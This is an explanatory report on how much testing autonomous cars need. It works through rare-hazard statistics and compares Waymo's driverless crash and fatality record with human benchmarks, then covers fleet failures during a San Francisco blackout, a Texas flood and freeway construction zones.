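| Average distance until the fleet has met every type | 750 million miles | 1.4 trillion miles |

In the second world engineers have fixed nearly 10,000 problems after a billion miles, and the car is 1% better than when they began.

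Koopman made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers who fix each failure they meet on the road soon run out of common hazards to fix, just as programmers run out of common bugs. If the tail is heavy, meaning that very rare events together make up a large share of all hazards, progress then stalls at a level that may still be unsafe, because each new failure is one of a kind. Koopman concluded that a car must be able to handle unfamiliar situations and recognize when it is in one, so that it can respond cautiously.

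Nobody knows how heavy driving's tail of rare events is. Reliability engineers often describe such slowing progress with a power law, in which the failure rate falls in proportion to t^(−β) after t test miles. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, tries exponents between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many miles, and at 0.3 it takes more than 2,000 times as many. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, chose these exponents for illustration, and the resulting mileages range from 4 trillion to a number with 21 zeros. That range is too wide to be a forecast, but it shows how much the mileage depends on the exponent.

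Developers can learn something about the tail by counting repeats in their own records. After 100 million miles, both worlds will have produced about 1,000 surprises. In the first world they belong to some 630 types, many of which have occurred twice or more. In the second, nearly every surprise is still the only one of its type. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule for using such counts, which he credited to Alan Turing. The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, estimates the chance that a new type will turn up on the next mile. If a company published this count, outsiders would learn far more from it than from the company's total mileage. However, it is difficult to decide when two surprises are of the same type.

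### Collecting every coupon

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked directly when testers may stop, in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* They treated it as a version of the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle in probability. Every packet of some product contains one of N different coupons at random, and the puzzle is how many packets a collector must buy, on average, to own the full set. The answer is

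N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which for large N is about N × (ln N + 0.58). Driving scenarios take the place of coupons, and recorded traffic takes the place of packets.

For 1,000 equally common hazards, the formula gives about 7,500 encounters, or 750 million miles. The fleet meets the first 500 types within about 70 million miles but needs another 100 million on average to meet the last one. Real hazards are not equally common, so the rarest types largely determine the total mileage.

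The method gives testers a principled reason to stop, unlike a round number of miles. It works well for a limited list, such as the ways one car can cut in front of another on a motorway. For the long tail, it depends on an assumption about how rare the rarest type is. Testers cannot get that figure from the recordings, which contain no examples of types that have never occurred.

### The curse of rarity

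Even when developers have anticipated a hazard, a neural network may have trouble learning to handle it. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce its average error over many examples. If very few examples contain danger, they contribute very little to the average, and the adjustments mostly reflect uneventful driving. A dangerous moment can also involve many variables, such as the speeds, positions and intentions of everyone nearby, so a handful of examples leaves most combinations uncovered.

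Tesla's figures put the rate at one major collision every 6 million miles, so a ten-second clip at 30 miles per hour has about a 1 in 72 million chance of containing one. If engineers trained the network on random clips in batches of 1,000, a major collision would appear about once every 72,000 batches. Safer cars would make this worse, since they produce fewer examples of danger.

Triggers help by picking out unusual clips, but a training set full of emergencies misrepresents how often emergencies happen. A network trained on it may brake for harmless shadows. Engineers must balance emergencies against ordinary driving, and they have few real examples to check the balance against. Liu and Feng see three ways forward: training methods that make better use of rare events, systems that generalise and reason better, and measures such as roadside sensors that make dangerous situations less frequent.

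### What generalisation would have to do

Perrone estimates that a busy junction with 50 road users, each described by ten quantities with a hundred possible values each, has 10^1000 possible configurations. No fleet will encounter more than a tiny fraction of them. This matters less than it seems, because most configurations are nearly identical to others and call for the same response, so learning from one also covers those similar to it.

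The same reasoning makes the example with a million hazards less daunting. If a network that learns one hazard can then handle 1,000 similar ones, the million types behave like 1,000, and a billion miles is plenty. If learning one hazard covers only ten types, there are 100,000 groups, and a billion miles reveals about 10% of them. Tesla's 18 billion would reveal about 83%. The dispute between Tesla and its critics is therefore mainly about how many similar hazards a network can handle after learning one, which can't be determined from the mileage total.

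Some evidence supports Tesla's case. In July 2026 it started driverless rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, having begun in Texas. The software evidently carries over from one city to another, although Tesla tested in the new places first and Florida's streets are not very unusual. New training techniques may help systems apply what they have learned to more situations. Ullrich and colleagues mention few-shot and zero-shot learning, in which a system learns to recognise a new kind of thing from a few examples or from none.

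But situations that look alike can need opposite responses. Cars should drive through puddles, and a car that has learned this from thousands of examples may drive into a flooded hole for the same reason. In August 2026 one of Tesla's Cybercabs, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, drove into a large water-filled pothole in an Austin car park at 5 mph, according to AutoGuide. Nobody was hurt. More miles would teach the car about potholes, but learning about puddles had probably done nothing to prepare it for a flooded one.

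### Hazards made to order

Simulation lets developers test rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. A developer who has thought of a hazard, or recorded it once, can generate thousands of variations overnight, such as a child running out earlier, a wetter road or a taller parked van. Developers can also run a search algorithm to look for scenarios where a system fails, a technique the monitor EvoEye relies on.

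Feng, Sun and colleagues went further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), training simulated vehicles by trial and error to create danger for the car under test. For most of a simulated drive, nothing these vehicles do could cause a crash, so the researchers kept only the critical moments in the training data. The vehicles learned when to cut in or brake abruptly and otherwise drove normally. The researchers then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

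Such a test produces far too many crashes, so the researchers had to correct for that. They weighted each crash by

p / q

where p is the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre in real traffic and q is its probability in the test. If drivers make a manoeuvre once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated vehicles make it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic, and the method reached it between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing would. At that speed RAND's 8.8 billion miles, for measuring a death rate to within 20%, would shrink to somewhere between 8.8 million and 88,000.

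The estimate is only as good as p, which comes from a model of how people drive. That model includes cut-ins and sudden braking because the recorded traffic does. If it leaves out mattresses falling from lorries, p is zero for that event, the simulated vehicles never drop one, and weighting can't correct the omission. The method makes known dangers easier to test despite their rarity, but it doesn't help with dangers missing from the model.

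World models learned from video add to the supply of driving data. These neural networks generate what a car's cameras would record next, given how the car moves. They differ from the world model inside the car, which represents the street at that moment. In 2025 the British company Wayve released GAIA-2, which generates views from several cameras and lets engineers choose the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Tesla has a similar simulator and can use it to replay an old failure with new software. In February 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, presented a world model built on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. It can generate scenes that Waymo's cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, because Genie 3 had learned from a huge variety of other videos.

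This improves on a simulator that engineers fill by hand, since the hazards may now come from anything people have filmed. But engineers still have to request rare events, such as an elephant on the road. If they let the model generate street scenes at random, rare events will be about as rare as in its training data. The model also gives no reliable value for p, because the number of elephant videos on the internet has little to do with the number of elephants on the road. Mobileye's objection to simulators applies here too, since a generated pedestrian may not react to the car as a real person would. Engineers can check these reactions against recordings for common situations, but not for rare ones.

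### A list that never closes

All these calculations assume a fixed set of hazards, but new kinds keep appearing. Suppose that in the example with a million types, 10,000 (1%) disappear every year and as many new ones replace them. Tesla's supervised fleet now drives about 16 billion miles a year, so it would take about six years on average to meet a given new type. At any time, about 64,000 types would be too recent for the fleet to have met them. A car would run into one of these about every 1.6 million miles, even if Tesla had fixed every older hazard perfectly. A larger fleet would find the new types sooner, but the first car to meet each one would still have to handle it without having learned about it.

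## Waymo's 271 million driverless miles: what the record shows

Waymo, whose taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, has the largest public record of driverless driving. On its safety pages, it reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in figures released that September. Phoenix accounts for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for almost 9 million. Tesla's driverless total was about 6 million miles in late November.

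Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash of the stated kind, whoever caused it. (The numbers in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
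| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation requires 96 events to measure a rate to within 20%. Waymo's 183 injury crashes exceed that, giving a margin of about 14%. If the human benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have 80% to 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Three serious crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely, but 58 would be expected at the benchmark rate, so a reduction smaller than 85% is very unlikely.

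Nearly half of the gap in injury crashes between Waymo and human drivers comes from collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo does least well in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

### How to build a human benchmark

Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes under its Standing General Order. At first the rule covered almost any physical contact, even scrapes that human drivers rarely report. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Part of that fall came from NHTSA raising the threshold for reporting in June 2025.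 Even now, 41% of the collisions in Waymo's record changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Waymo therefore compares only outcomes that both sides record fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Its analysts build the human side in four steps:

- They take police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state databases, for the counties where Waymo operates.
- They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because the comparison covers surface streets.
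- They divide the map into cells and give most weight to those where Waymo's cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so this usually raises the benchmark for a taxi service.
- They correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. The reported number then has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47.

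The last correction is the easiest to question, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which if anything makes human drivers look safer in those comparisons.

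The human crash rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 75% worse if its crashed vehicles were compared with that figure.

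Waymo's safety advantage could almost disappear if its record were compared with a poorly chosen benchmark. RAND's national rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Waymo has 67 injury crashes over the same distance. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads and leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco alone is 671. Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its mileage by map cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or change its assumptions.

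### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, built their own benchmark. They began with the reports that all operators of Level 4 cars filed from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those where a person was driving, those that were not really crashes, and two with no usable description, which left 736.

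They then read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes for 80 of the 736 incidents and maybe for 79, together 22%. Counting every "maybe" as a yes makes the driverless cars look worse.

Those 159 crashes come from several companies. Waymo had 89 of them, including 64 with no driver in the car. Those 64 happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

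| City, 2021–2024 | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% to 4% higher than the human rate, but the distance driven was too short for the difference to mean much. A fleet with a third of the human crash rate would still have two or more crashes over that distance about one time in eight.

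The 35% reduction in San Francisco deserves more attention because 25 crashes is not a negligible number, though the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain why the gap between Waymo and human drivers is small there, and the study's numbers support this. Over half of the human crashes that San Francisco's police recorded involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the damage threshold for a police report is also lower. Minor crashes in San Francisco probably often go unrecorded, which would make human drivers look better there. The benchmark also covers Oakland and other suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city.

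Reasonable benchmarks for human drivers can differ widely. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported injuries explains less than half of the difference, and most of the rest probably comes from differences in the streets each benchmark includes. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city.

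Across all four cities, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. It chose areas, handled unreported crashes and selected Waymo's incidents differently from Waymo, so the agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real. But the two studies are not fully independent, because the mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo.

### Who hits whom

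In 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a 40% lower rate than human drivers, which doesn't suggest that they provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly. However, the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with no difference.

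Understanding AI's independent review, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, also found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of the 78 crashes it examined from August 2025 to March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports a typical case in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind after it stopped for a pedestrian. The police cited the driver for following too closely.

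Such judgements rest heavily on the companies' own descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify all operators' crash reports and checked the results against coded data on where the vehicles touched. The coded data identified 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model, given only the companies' text, classified just 7 of them that way. Jang then used the coded data alone and still found that automated cars rarely struck the other vehicle in rear-end crashes. In the more severe of these, they struck another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers are on each side equally often.

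### The deaths

At the rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over 271 million miles. If no one had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars over that distance, RAND's formula for a test without failures would have given 94.8% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, just short of the usual 95%. But three people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, two of them during the period those miles cover.

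On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was involved in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that killed one person and a pet. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo attributed the crash to a human driver.

On 14 September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the left rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph for a right turn. A second car then hit the rider. Police later identified its driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge.

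On 7 August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him into the opposite lane, where he made contact with an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account. Waymo said its car detected the man, slowed and made contact with him at about 5 mph.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026), a Texas injury lawyer, is more cautious. Reyes points out that the evidence consists of preliminary police accounts and company reports, and that the hit-and-run charge in Tempe does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

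Excluding these deaths because other drivers seem to have caused them would bias the comparison, since the human benchmark includes many drivers who were not at fault in their fatal crashes.

RAND's rate is also the wrong benchmark for these roads. The national figure has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), but it counts deaths, and it includes freeways. The institute's data allow a closer match. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate they would have about 6 over Waymo's distance, against Waymo's 2. (The Dallas crash came after June, and Dallas is not among the five cities in the mileage.)

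If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the local human rate, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer in the miles they have driven. At RAND's rate, the chance would be 43%. The local rate is the better benchmark, but it is probably somewhat too high, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and faster streets than Waymo mostly uses. Two fatal crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

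Waymo could fairly soon have driven enough to support the modest claim that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. With three fatal crashes so far and a benchmark of 2.2 per 100 million miles, it would need about 350 million miles to reach 95% confidence. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. But each further fatal crash adds about 65 million miles to the requirement, and Waymo cannot prevent all of them. In November 2026, Phoenix police were investigating a crash that involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). To measure its fatal crash rate to within 20%, Waymo would have to drive about 13 billion miles if such crashes stay as rare as they are now.

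The 95% reduction in serious crashes applies to deaths only if a driverless car has the same ratio of lesser to fatal crashes as a human driver, as Bishop assumed. On these streets human drivers have roughly ten serious crashes for every fatal one. Waymo has had three serious crashes, and two of them are probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Three crashes are too few to establish a ratio, but they don't support Bishop's assumption.

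Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if their software had replaced each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations covered only crashes that happened with people driving, they provide no evidence about deaths that only a machine would cause.

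### Average drivers, slow streets and empty cars

Much of the criticism concerns the drivers in the benchmark. They include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars, and Streetsblog USA called that benchmark "way too low". Waymo replies that it wants to know what happens when its cars replace the driving people actually do. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either actual drivers or a higher standard, but warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a system safe.

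Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is nearly as large when the comparison is limited to newer cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, carried out by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Compared with all human-driven cars, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so modern safety equipment explains very little of the gap.

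Waymo's record shows that its cars beat the average driver by a wide margin, but not how they compare with a sober, attentive one. Waymo makes that comparison in simulation, using a model of such a driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive on real roads, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated.

The streets are harder to match. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo's weighting by map cell helps, since it compares cars in the same neighbourhood, but it cannot separate a quiet side street from the main road one block away. It also doesn't account for the time of day. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If that is because its taxis drive more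 at night, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark understates the human crash rate for comparable driving.

Driverless taxis also travel empty between customers, when there is nobody inside to injure. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, the car was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injure someone. This weakens the injury comparison, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries. The reduction for pedestrians, who are never inside the car, is even larger.

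### What crash totals leave out

In 2026 a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo running a red light at a busy junction and driving through moving traffic. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. Other drivers avoided the car, so the incident is not counted in any of the totals above. Nor are incidents in which a Waymo illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocks a street, although faults of this kind have led to recalls.

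Waymo replies that its cars meet difficult situations every day, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and could not have such low crash rates if they handled these situations badly. This is convincing for common situations. But a fault that causes an injury once in 100 million miles would have caused only about three of the 183 injury crashes so far, so finding and repairing it would barely change the total. For rare faults, Waymo relies on its safety case, which it applies to each new software release before the cars run that release.

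One unusual event can outweigh a good average safety record. In 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Cruise had not caused the first collision, but it took its driverless cars off the road the same month, and the programme later ended. Three years later the man in Dallas came into a Waymo's path in much the same way.

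Cruise did not publish enough about its mileage for anyone to tell whether it was safer than human drivers. The same problem affects most of the industry. Reyes counted 1,434 crashes of automated cars in NHTSA's files for June 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo was involved in 1,200 of them. Waymo may crash more often per mile than its competitors, or it may simply drive far more, and we can't tell which without every company's mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place. Jang compared the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage but cannot show which of them crash less often. A much smaller share of the automated cars' crashes involve a single vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic.

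### New cities and new roads

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that their results may not hold where Waymo goes next.

Waymo was new to Austin at the end of 2024, with two reportable crashes there and no evidence that it was better than human drivers. Eighteen months later it had driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Atlanta followed, with 87% fewer. These results make it more plausible that the software will do well in the next warm American city, but the evidence from each city came only after passengers had been riding there for some time. The totals also combine many software versions, and how much the old miles count for a new version is a separate statistical problem.

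Results from one city apply less well to another when the kind of driving differs. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. None of its five cities gets much snow, so both the cars' record and the human benchmark include little driving in snow. Waymo has introduced a new taxi, the Ojai, that is better equipped for snowy roads.

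## Blackout, flood and roadworks: what Waymo's cars met in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's crash record comes mostly from ordinary days. Between December 2025 and May 2026, its fleet also encountered a power cut across much of San Francisco, a flash flood in Texas and several closed freeway lanes, and some of the cars had trouble each time. The flood and the closed lanes led to software recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it with an update.

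### A third of San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Hundreds of traffic lights went dark, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025).

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and its software treats them as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and the cars then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But before crossing, a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation to remote assistance, a team of people who help when the software is uncertain what to do. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages.

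During the outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or stalled cars, but an invented example shows how such a team becomes a bottleneck. Suppose the team can answer 40 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10, so hardly any cars wait. A blackout raises requests to 60 a minute. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests. It stops growing when a third of the fleet is waiting, since the other two thirds then send 40 requests a minute. Hiring a few more people would shorten the queue, but a team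 large enough for the worst day would have almost nothing to do on other days.

A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free a particular car before another can move, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening. Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage, which is fair, since police had to direct traffic by hand at many junctions. But it acknowledged that its slow responses had added to the congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie later warned state officials that in a major emergency, stalled vehicles could have blocked fire engines and ambulances.

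In response, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This relieves the bottleneck by relaxing a safeguard. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that the cars can do without it. Even if none of them ended in a crash, RAND's formula for a test without failures gives 95% confidence only that the cars crash in fewer than one in 2,300 crossings. People also confirmed some of those crossings, and the updated cars will probably ask for confirmation less often.

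### Thousands of cars with the same driver

In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several components that would normally fail separately fail together. For example, a backup generator doesn't help if it shares an empty fuel tank with the main one. Waymo's cars vary even less than the separately written programs that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because they run the same software, and during the blackout they also depended on the same remote staff. Human drivers make many mistakes at dark junctions, but they don't all make the same mistake in the same hour.

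This affects how much anyone can learn from a given number of miles. RAND's margin of error, 1.96/√x for x failures, assumes that the failures are independent. If several cars fail in one incident, only the incidents are independent, and the margin becomes

1.96 × √(k₁² + k₂² + …) / (k₁ + k₂ + …)

where k₁ is the number of cars that failed in the first incident, k₂ the number in the second, and so on. If every incident involves a single car, this is the same as RAND's formula.

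Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and 20 of its cars block a junction. The company would report one blocked junction per 5 million miles whether these blockages happened on 20 different days for unrelated reasons or all in one power cut. In the first case, the margin is 44%. In the second, the formula gives 196%, which would allow a negative rate, so the approximation no longer works. An exact calculation for a single incident puts the true rate between a fortieth of the observed rate and more than five times that rate.

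A record without deaths is also weaker evidence of safety if deaths come in clusters. A fleet as deadly as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing RAND's 275 million miles without a death if its deaths are independent. If they came five at a time, the fleet would average 0.6 fatal incidents over that distance instead of three, and its chance of a clean record would be 55%. Testers would need nearly 1.4 billion miles to bring that chance back down to 5%.

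No driverless fleet has killed five people, an arbitrary threshold, in one incident. An earthquake is the obvious candidate for causing such an event, because it could confront every car in a city with dark signals, broken roads and fire engines at once. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by requiring some proof that the company will handle an earthquake properly.

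The correction is probably small for everyday crashes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are spread over many streets and several years, and most presumably involved one Waymo each, so the evidence for its 82% reduction in such crashes remains strong. The correction matters for rare conditions that affect a whole city, which are also the conditions in which Waymo has driven the fewest miles.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

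Waymo started carrying passengers in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. Two months later, one of its cars got stuck in floodwater there. Then, on 20 April, 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit that day.

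According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported.

The sensors and world model had detected the water, so the mistake came in choosing what to do. The filing defines the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, but gives no cause. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped in a lane on a fast road, but this is a guess. The defect would count as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, since nothing had broken. A runtime monitor that looks for unfamiliar input would probably not have saved the car, because the car had already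 recognised the danger.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. In the recall filing, Waymo called the new limits an interim remedy and said the final one was still in development. Until that was ready, the cars' response to water stayed the same, and Waymo relied on keeping them away from floods.

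In May a Waymo got stranded in Atlanta after a downpour. The company suspended service there and in four Texas cities, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Riders in San Antonio had to wait until mid-September, though Texas Public Radio had expected service to return within days. By then Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the cars' routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

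A storm tested these improvements on 18 November, when San Francisco's city centre had its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road because of the forecast, and it suspended the service shortly after 11 in the morning. Infobae reports that at least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets, and that remote staff took half an hour to move one with a passenger aboard into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a car standing in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steered around it. If these cars stopped because their software now treats water more cautiously, the change has made passengers safer, but the stopped cars could block an ambulance.

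### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to a select group of customers in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). This greatly extended the cars' operational design domain. Waymo's good crash record excludes freeways, so it could not show how well the cars would drive there.

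Waymo's second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists incidents that began five months later. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

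A list of planned closures might have kept the six Phoenix cars off the ramps, because they failed to recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Better cone detection would not fix the second problem, because a car can detect the cones and still drive between them if its scoring formula rates whatever is in its own lane as worse.

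Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car had accelerated among the signs and lights, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

These 13 entries are a real case of the clustering in the power-cut example. They came in groups of 1, 5 and 7. As 13 independent failures, they would give the rate of entries per freeway mile to within 54%. With the groups taken into account, the margin is

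1.96 × √(1 + 25 + 49) / 13 ≈ 1.31

or 131%. Thirteen entries on three dates are worth about as much as two separate ones, and Waymo would need nearly six times as many freeway miles to reach the precision that the raw count seems to offer. With so few groups even the 131% is rough.

Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance to help a car that has strayed into a zone, which adds another task for a team that a crisis can overload. Every driverless car received the update between 16 and 29 June. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that passenger trips on freeways resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, after a period of upgrades, simulation and testing.

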